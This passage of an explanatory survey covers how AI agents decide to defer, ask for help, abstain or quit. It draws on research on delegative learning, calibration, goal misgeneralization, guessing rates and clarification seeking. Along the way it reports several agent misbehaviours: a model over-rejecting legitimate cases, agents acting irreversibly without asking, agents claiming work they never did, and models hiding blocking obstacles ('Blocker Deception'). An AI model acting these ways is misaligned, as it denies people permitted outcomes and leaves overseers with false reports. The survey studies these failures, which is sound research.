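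Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the supervisor's and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can even do better than the supervisor. In one of their examples, the supervisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

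Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event *E* in a suitable class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. The number *c<sub>E</sub>* compares it with the prior probability of a "doomsday" version, which is identical until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, both versions predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the doomsday version less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doomsday version stays among the environments the agent considers, and causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if every action might cause *E*, without needing to be told what *E* is or that it is bad.

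No guarantee was possible in Heaven or Hell because no evidence can distinguish its two worlds. Here the agent can hand the decision to someone else, so the same kind of ambiguity keeps it cautious.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true environment has a prior probability of 1% and the doomsday version is a thousandth as probable, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the supervisor act alone at first, so that the true environment becomes more probable before the agent takes over. If its probability reached 50%, β = 0.999995 would be enough. The supervisor must also be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't rule out the supervisor causing *E*.

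The proof assumes that the true environment and the supervisor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and calculating the probabilities is generally intractable. The performance results also don't show how long the agent takes to match the supervisor. Plaut and colleagues object that these results compare the agent and the supervisor from the position the agent has already reached, so an agent in Hell would count as matching a supervisor who was stuck there too. The separate safety result partly answers this objection, since it shows that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause a catastrophe.

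### Learning from what a careful advisor never does

Kosoy gives a regret bound that counts the full loss from traps by assuming more about the supervisor, whom she calls the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least some small probability of taking the best action in every state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the approach required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

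The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in this state. If one does, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates the step to the advisor and observes what the advisor does and what happens.

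Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*, but falls into a trap where the reward is 0 forever if it takes *b*. In the only other hypothesis, the two actions are swapped. Without help, no algorithm can do well in both cases. With an advisor, the agent delegates once and sees the advisor choose *a*. An advisor who avoids traps would never choose *a* if it led to one, so the agent rules out the second hypothesis and needs no further help.

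Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives the agent an effective horizon of *T* = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret grows at most like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, and the number of delegations at most like *T*<sup>1/4</sup>. For a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 32, before other factors. One of those factors grows at least as fast as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it multiplies the regret bound by at least 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps.

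The agent still takes small risks. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise even a very unlikely danger would make it delegate. It may occasionally drop the true hypothesis and enter a trap. The theorem bounds the chance of this, and the threshold is lower for longer horizons.

The approaches differ in what they ask of the supervisor and of the agent's knowledge:

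| Approach | Supervisor | What the agent needs | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | May be suboptimal | Exact distances, and a learnable class containing the supervisor's policy | The supervisor |
| Liaw and Plaut | None | A safe way to abstain, distances, and a limit on how fast rewards change | The best choice for each input |
| Cohen and Hutter | May be suboptimal, but must avoid the catastrophe | Lists containing the true environment and the supervisor's policy | The supervisor, in the long run |
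| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and finitely many states | The best possible policy |

A designer who relies on distances must make sure they reflect consequences as well as appearances. A supervisor might tell the coffee-making robot to push a cheap vase out of the way. If an heirloom looks almost the same, the robot will measure a small distance, propose the same action and not ask for help. A robot that relies on a prior could allow for some vases being precious, but only if its designer included that hypothesis.

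## How can an agent tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations needs a signal that a situation is unfamiliar before it acts. The regret theorem for agents with a supervisor assumes a perfect signal. Real agents use imperfect ones, such as the distance to stored cases, the probability of the preferred answer, or disagreement among several models.

### Novelty and ambiguity

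A situation is novel if the agent has no similar past case. It is ambiguous if the agent has many similar cases that turned out differently. Let *k*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a new request *x* and past request *i*, and let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the past request was legitimate and 0 if not. Two numbers then separate novelty from ambiguity:

$$N(x)=\sum_i k(x,x_i), \qquad \hat p(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{N(x)}.$$

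*N* measures how much relevant evidence there is, and *p̂* is the share of it that favours "legitimate".

Suppose a customer reports goods damaged in the post. The shop has 40 past claims with a similarity of 0.9 to this one, half of them legitimate, so *N* is 36 and *p̂* is 50%. For the concert ticket, the closest cases are three claims from customers who changed their minds, each with a similarity of 0.1 and all legitimate. *N* is only 0.3, but *p̂* is 100%. An agent that looks only at *p̂* and asks when it is near 50% will ask about the damaged goods but pay for the ticket without asking.

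The agent would learn a lot about concert tickets from the manager's answer but little about damage claims, where a photograph from the customer would help more.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistics company's system for auditing damaged parcels. The system's developers improve its written rules by sorting mistakes according to whether a rule was missing, a rule prescribed the wrong action, or several rules conflicted. Missing rules correspond roughly to novelty and conflicting rules to ambiguity. But this diagnosis needs a human auditor's decision for comparison, so it comes too late to help with the case itself.

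In live use, the system approves any case its rules leave unresolved. This is a default prior, since about 75% of all cases deserve approval. When the researchers instead passed the unresolved cases to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of cases because the model rejected too many.

This is evidence for using a default over a second opinion from a model that doesn't know the base rate, but it is weaker evidence that the default handles unusual cases well. On the middle set, approving everything would have been right 76.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the whole system. The human auditors also saw the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have biased the answers counted as correct towards it.

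### When does a memory report that nothing matches?

A memory that always returns its closest entries will never report that it has no relevant belief. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, present a memory for language-model agents that keeps rival explanations of what the agent has observed, each with a probability. If a web service stops responding, for example, the memory can hold both "broken" and "temporarily busy". It ranks entries by

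$$\text{score}=\text{similarity}\times\lambda^{\tau},$$

where τ is the number of steps since the entry last changed and λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. The similarity combines closeness in meaning with shared words. The agent receives the 20 or 30 entries with the highest scores, however low those scores are.

If a refund agent with this memory looked up the concert ticket, it would receive 20 beliefs about parcels and returns. Each new belief enters the memory with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, which Liao and colleagues describe as a confidence score, not a calibrated probability. The agent would therefore see 20 beliefs with fairly high scores and would have to notice for itself that none was relevant.

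The obvious remedy is to set a minimum similarity below which the memory returns nothing. This minimum should apply to similarity alone, because the combined score also falls with time since an entry's last update, and a cut-off on it would treat old knowledge as missing. In the household tasks that the researchers tested, λ was 0.1, so an entry with a similarity of 0.9 would score only 0.009 two steps after its last update.

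Suppose the shop adds a cut-off, and the agent asks a manager who is always right whenever no stored case reaches it. A higher cut-off catches more unfamiliar requests, but also more familiar ones that a customer has worded oddly. Asking instead of approving saves 11 on an average unfamiliar request (16 − 5) and wastes 1 on an average familiar one (5 − 4). With invented detection rates, the costs for all 1,000 requests are:

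| Cut-off | Familiar requests flagged | Unfamiliar requests flagged | Total cost | Cost of asking about as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 4,780 | 5,188 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 90 | 4,390 | 5,146 |
| Above 1 | 900 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Whether the agent finds that "no belief matches" depends on the minimum score that counts as a match. This result never occurs if there is no minimum, and always occurs if the minimum is above 1. With the penalties used here, always asking leads to a slightly lower total penalty than never asking, so even a useless detector would seem to help. To show that it is useful, a detector has to do better than an agent that asks equally often but at random.

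The shop can estimate the second column by counting how many ordinary requests in its records each cut-off flags, but it has no records of the requests the detector is meant to catch, so it can't estimate the third column this way.

### What do a language model's probabilities reveal?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the probability of its chosen answer is a measure of confidence that needs no extra computation. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this measure on 15 chat models from several developers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets by giving a single letter, and the researchers recorded that letter's probability.

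Most of the models were overconfident, giving their answers probabilities above 95% even where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07).

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, its calibration would be poor, but a cut-off at 0.85 would separate them perfectly. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%. The weakest model, Falcon 7B, reached 52.5%, and the most accurate, GPT-4o, reached 84.2%. Across the 15 models, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (correlation 0.81).

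Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain whenever the probability fell below a cut-off, which they chose using only 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. The scores below are per 100 questions:

| Model | Always answers | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 |
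| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 |

Among the models that started with a positive score, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most. Falcon 7B improved greatly, but its score was still below the 0 it would have received for never answering.

An agent should fit the cut-off to checked examples instead of applying Chow's rule to the raw probabilities. But the 20 questions came from the same datasets as the test, so the study shows that probabilities help predict ordinary mistakes, not that they help identify a new kind of question. The refund classifier's probability drifts towards 90% on unfamiliar requests, so those requests would pass any cut-off that lets typical ones through.

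Plaut and colleagues point out a difficulty that doesn't appear with multiple-choice questions. When a model writes freely, its top probability can be low because there are several good answers or because it has none. *When are likely answers right?* also reports that searching for the most probable answer often produces answers that are more probable but less often correct.

The overconfidence seems to come from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that models without this training are well calibrated on open-ended questions, as measured by comparing samples of their answers. Plaut concludes that this training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

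### A coin in the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested an agent in a changed situation where it remained fully competent. They used the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fit everything that happened in training, and the agent had learned to go to the right.

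Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as supervisor and supplied one action per request. The researchers chose cut-offs from percentiles of the agent's scores on the old levels, without using the new ones. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred action was lower than it had been on 80% of training steps. They ran 1,000 levels for each setting and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked.

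Asking for help based on any of five signals from the agent's action probabilities worked better than never asking, with no significant difference between the signals. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a single point, then scores each new input by its distance from that point. It did barely better than the action probabilities when applied to the raw picture, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the picture, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments, which clearly beat the action probabilities.

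To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. Both beat every other method and the supervisor playing alone. The controller that saw the picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

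This suggests that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. Training didn't reward the agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level, so a detector using this representation can't detect that the coin has moved. A refund agent trained without concert tickets might similarly discard the word "concert" before the detector computes any distance. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred this from the controllers' behaviour.

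Plaut describes a later version of the experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the supervisor takes over for the rest of the level after a single request. The baseline is an agent that decides by lot at the start of each level whether to hand over. If it hands over with probability *p*, its average reward is

$$R(p)=(1-p)\,R_{\text{agent}}+p\,R_{\text{supervisor}},$$

a straight line from the agent's own result to the supervisor's. A useful signal gives a curve above this line, because it spends the same number of requests on the levels where the agent needs them.

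The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent's highest action probability was low, and the other asked at random moments during the level. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble beat the straight line. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a warning, and it resembles a KWIK learner that keeps a handful of hypotheses instead of all of them. If every network has learned to go right, they will agree as the agent passes the coin, and there will be no warning. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is also a subtler change than those researchers usually design novelty detectors for.

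Asking for help when action probabilities were low did worse than asking at random moments in the 2024 experiment, but low probabilities were among the best signals in the 2026 one. This is probably because a different party had control after a request. In 2024, a request at the right-hand wall brought only one action, but in 2026 it let a supervisor take over and go back for the coin.

Asking at random moments works for a similar reason. If the agent asks with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it has asked by step *t* is

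$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

If an agent has a *q* = 1% chance of asking for help at each step, the chance that it has asked at least once is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, so the long levels are mostly those where it has missed the coin and is standing at the wall. Most requests therefore happen during failures, even though the rule doesn't detect anything about the coin.

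But this works only because standing at the wall does no harm. If touching the wall killed the agent at step 60, the agent would have asked for help in time on only 45% of levels, however obvious the misplaced coin was. Plaut acknowledges this and proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal is fatal. The refund agent is closer to that version, because a wrong payment closes the case, so there is no long delay from which the agent could tell that something is wrong.

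More varied training also solves this problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But the designer has to think of the change beforehand, as with the coffee robot's vase. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for the harder case across a range of environments. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, and must decide when to hand over control in a changed environment.

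### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Instead of looking for signs of unfamiliarity, a designer can train the agent to predict whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. At every step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded it for success and added a term for accurate confidence based on the Brier score, with *Y* = 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one:

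$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

The training algorithm already makes several attempts at each task, so their outcomes provide the labels at no extra cost.

The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would have had a Brier score of about 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

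The agent's confidence rankings are better evidence that it learned more than a default. About 20% of attempts succeeded overall. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 49% led to success before training and 56% to 66% did afterwards. The AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agents solved about as many tasks as before.

Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and found that the agent's confidence became no better at telling them apart. The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not when a particular attempt was going wrong, so its confidence was close to a back-off estimate for a narrower class of tasks. In a second environment, TextWorld, early confidence did become better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, though part of that gain may have come from the agent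 stating its confidence more often. The tests used new tasks from the environments the agent had trained in, so they don't show how it would judge an unfamiliar kind of task.

A score that ranked earlier steps above later ones had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps. The untrained agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and no trained version's confidence exceeded 0.82. Elapsed time also explains why asking at random moments worked in CoinRun, but it becomes informative only after the agent has been failing for a while. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

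If the agent states no confidence, or states it in the wrong format, the experiment's software records a default of 0.5. A recorded 0.5 can therefore mean either that the agent judged its chances to be even or that it gave no valid answer. These two cases are easy to confuse because the untrained agent also stated exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check.

Substituting a default value when the agent doesn't state its confidence can affect results. In a separate experiment with recorded ALFWorld attempts, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.52 with the substituted values and 0.61 on the steps where it had stated a confidence. Some of the reported improvement to 0.68 may therefore come from the agent learning to state a confidence at all. On recorded shopping tasks, the untrained model stated its confidence correctly only 8% of the time, so its score there mostly reflected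 the default value.

Plaut and colleagues instead recorded a probability of zero for the 0.4% of answers they couldn't read, and counted those answers as wrong. If an agent asks for help whenever its confidence is below 30%, recording a missing value as zero makes it ask, while recording it as 0.5 lets it carry on. A separate entry for "no value given" would let the designer decide what the agent should do in that case.

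## How do language-model agents behave when they do not know enough to act?

A language model can write a fluent answer even when it lacks the information to answer correctly. Its behavior in such cases is easiest to study with factual questions, because an evaluator can check every answer and count how often the model responds with some form of "I don't know."

### Guessing at facts

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of the factual questions that it can't answer correctly. The firm, which compares AI models, found very different rates for other leading models in autumn 2026:

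| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the test, defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

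The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest. It is wrong on about 6 questions in 100. Another model answers only 40% correctly but guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, so it is wrong on about 7 in 100. The second model makes more mistakes despite its much lower rate because it knows far fewer of the answers.

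The test's top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, shows the same pattern. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, a right answer counted as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If that scoring still applies, Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of questions and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its guessing rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, nearly the same as Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

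"Guessing" is also an imprecise word for what the test counts. A model may give a wrong answer because it lacked the information, or because it learned something false and had high confidence in it. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, so the rate excludes it.

These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. (The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the later 59%.)

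### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, however small *p* is.

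Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions, and a guess on any of the other 300 has a 5% chance of being right. The model that abstains on those 300 scores 700, while the one that guesses scores about 715 and ranks higher despite giving about 285 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. The average reward for answering is then

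$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model's score falls from 715 to −140, while the other model still has 700. This is Chow's rule in another form, with the threshold announced beforehand.

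They want the makers of the leading tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for false answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. The scoring that Artificial Analysis launched in 2025 already follows the formula with *t* at 50%, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

A shop would need a higher threshold. The refund agent's cut-off for approving a request, 87.5%, corresponds to a penalty of 7. If each of Fable 5.2's wrong answers cost 7 points instead of 1, its net score would be about 79 − 84 = −5, roughly what a model would get for never answering. (If it knew about the heavier penalty, it might answer fewer questions.)

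Better grading removes a reason to guess but doesn't give the model the value of *p*, and the refund agent's 90% default would still exceed the threshold. The incentive argument also can't fully explain current behaviour, since Gemini 4 Argon has a guessing rate of 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 59%, even though their developers compete on many of the same tests. What a model does by default depends on its whole training, as the experiments with "I don't know" labels showed.

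### Questions without an answer

Every question on a factual test has an answer that the model could in principle know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that a model should decline to answer for other reasons as well. Its 20 datasets include questions that nobody can answer, questions that leave out necessary details, and questions that rest on a false premise or outdated information.

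Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training usually targets. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

Those models are now well over a year old. Gemini 4 Carbon's rates, 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, are consistent with the idea that more reasoning leads to less abstention, but one model at two settings is weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a newer model can guess much less without becoming less accurate.

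The effect may occur because training on reasoning problems rewards reaching a final answer. The model would then treat a problem with a missing number as a hard problem, fill in a typical value and continue.

### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

An agent with a search tool can also look up a missing fact, but it then has to decide when it has found enough. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined this decision in agents that alternate between reasoning, searching and reading before they answer.

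At each turn, the researchers gave the retrieved evidence one point if it was clear and one if it contained enough information to answer the question. Evidence that earned both points counted as good. They defined the ideal agent as one that answers if and only if it has good evidence. Three experts annotated 190 recorded attempts to develop the labels, and the language model GPT-4.1-mini then applied them to 28,493 attempts on seven sets of questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

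All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, or versions of it. One group had only basic instructions, another also saw a few worked examples, and the third had learned to search through reinforcement learning:

| Agents | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
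| Worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Premature answers were far more common than excessive caution in every group. Reinforcement learning cut premature answers by almost half but left more questions unanswered. Calibration error, shown in the last column, barely changed. In this study, the term means how far the agent departs from the ideal policy across all turns, regardless of its stated confidence, so an agent that keeps searching after it has enough evidence also adds to the error.

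The agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence and 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence. If right answers were worth 1 point and wrong ones −1, the supposedly ideal policy of answering only with good evidence would average −0.37 per answer, which is worse than never answering. Whether an agent has enough evidence to answer depends on how bad a mistake would be and how well the agent can use what it has read, as well as on what the documents contain.

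Shao and colleagues also checked whether the agents' reasoning was based on the evidence they had retrieved. In the best group, which had worked examples, that evidence supported only 27% of reasoning steps, and 28% of the steps in which the agent assessed what it still needed to know. An agent that uses such an assessment to ask for help might ask about the wrong thing.

When their evidence was poor, the agents improved it fastest by refining their query or following up on something they had found. Repeating the same search hardly helped. So searching further can be better than answering or giving up, if the agent changes its approach after a failed search.

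### Acting on a vague instruction

An agent can't find out what a customer had in mind by searching. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether agents notice that an instruction is incomplete. It used tasks from an online shopping simulation and a text-based household simulation, and made half of them vague. The vague shopping tasks left out words such as "black" or "leather" and gave only the type of product and the price limit. The vague household tasks left out either the object or the place, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked for clarification on a vague task received the original instruction and continued.

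Matsnev tested three prompting methods on five models. In the first, the agent states its confidence in each action. In the second, it also sees its confidence statements from earlier steps. In the third, Matsnev's own, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, before acting. If the rating is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification. It then states its confidence in the action. The two ratings are separate because a single low score could mean either that the task is difficult or that the customer has left something out.

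Separating the two led to better-targeted questions. Matsnev measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked a question with the share of its questions that concerned vague tasks. Across the five models, his method scored an average of about 0.28 higher than the first method and 0.21 higher than the second.

An agent that asks about everything is a useful comparison. It catches every vague task, and half its questions are warranted, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and only 0.46 in the shop. The averages hide large differences between models:

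| Agent | Shop: vague tasks it asked about | Shop: questions that were warranted | Household: vague tasks it asked about | Household: questions that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Always asks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked a needless question about the household. It chose correctly between asking and acting on 76% of tasks there, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks, but its F1 score of 0.64 was lower than that agent's. The F1 score does not count correct decisions not to ask, so it favours agents that ask often.

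In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked only about 15 questions, and most of those were about instructions that were already complete. A likely reason is that a vague order still has an obvious default. If a customer asks for a shirt under $30, the agent can pick any shirt under $30, and the simulation won't stop it. "Put a mug somewhere" has no equally obvious default. Agents may therefore be least likely to notice missing information when a plausible default is available, and other people may not notice it then either.

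Stated confidence was a poor guide to success. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate under all three methods, in both simulations with vague tasks and in three standard test environments. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Average success across all models and environments fell from 28.6% with the first method to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents, but with roughly 2,500 attempts per method, a drop that small could be due to chance.

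Some confidence scores that seem informative mostly measure how long an attempt takes. Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidence statements on ordinary household tasks with random numbers and combined the numbers from each attempt using a product rule. The resulting scores still separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, about as well as the real statements did. Lin and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with up to 50 steps, that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

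They also show why accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to predict whether a task will succeed. Suppose a task succeeds only if all ten of its steps do, and an agent is right to be 90% confident in each step. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If all ten steps rest on one assumption and succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time. If exactly one step goes wrong in every attempt, it never succeeds. On real tasks, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked, as one would expect when an agent fills a gap in its knowledge early and builds on the result.

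### Letting an agent quit

The agents described so far had to answer, ask or carry on. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, also let agents quit. They tested 12 models on 144 tasks in which a careless action could do harm. A language model simulated the tools, so no real account or file was at risk. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

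With explicit instructions about when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.39 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. This appears to be a very good tradeoff. The instructions also require no new training and no available supervisor.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the option to quit. The explicit instructions also told the agent to pay attention to safety, and that alone might have made it more careful. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test agents with the same safety wording but no option to quit.

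Average scores also don't measure whether the agents quit at the right moments. An agent that quits before its first action changes nothing, but if it quits halfway, it can leave a customer with a cancelled flight and no replacement. For the refund agent, quitting is safe only if someone handles the request later. Otherwise it amounts to a refusal, which costs the shop 20 whenever the request was legitimate.

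### What users notice

Simulated tasks show how agents can fail, but not which failures trouble users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for complaints about agents in 163,487 posts written on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted only cases where an agent went about the job in a way the user hadn't wanted, and left out those where it wasn't able to do the job. A language model sorted the complaints into 23 categories and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

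In 4.2% of the instances, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 1.2%, it asked for permission or input when it should have kept working. Users complained about too few questions more than three times as often as about too many. In one paraphrased post, a user says that a human colleague "would pause and ask" where GitHub's coding agent does not.

This ratio doesn't show that agents ask too little, because people are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. The category also includes cases where the agent lacked permission rather than knowledge. An agent may know exactly what deleting a folder will do without having permission to delete it.

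Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the shares as frequencies, and their follow-up study supports the warning. They showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. How often people had encountered a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). Before seeing the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure of the relevant kind.

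False confidence was one of the most familiar problems, though it made up only 3.6% of the instances on Reddit. Of the 17 people who rated it, 13 had seen an agent express more certainty than it should have. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to the user despite the evidence.

The users also judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, and people who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than people who had. These are only opinions, since the researchers didn't test whether anyone caught a failure. But they suggest a bias in any record based on complaints, including the shop's. If nobody notices a wrongly paid refund, it never enters the figures the agent uses to form its next default.

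### Obstacles that go unmentioned

An agent can also make a gap hard to notice by not mentioning it. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

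Suppose the shop asks an agent for the year's total refunds, but the file for March is missing. The agent could stop and ask for the file. It could also estimate March from the average of the other eleven months and add a note saying so, which would often be good enough. Without the note, the manager sees a plausible total and has no reason to doubt it or look for the file.

This failure is different from not detecting that something is missing. An agent that got an error when it tried to open the file already had a clear signal, so a better detector of unfamiliar situations wouldn't help. The agent needs a reason to report what it found. The difference that instructions made in Codex suggests that models can often do this when told to. On Reddit, the related complaint that an agent had reported work it never did made up 10.3% of the instances, two and a half times the share for acting without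 asking.

### Treating a real system as a simulation

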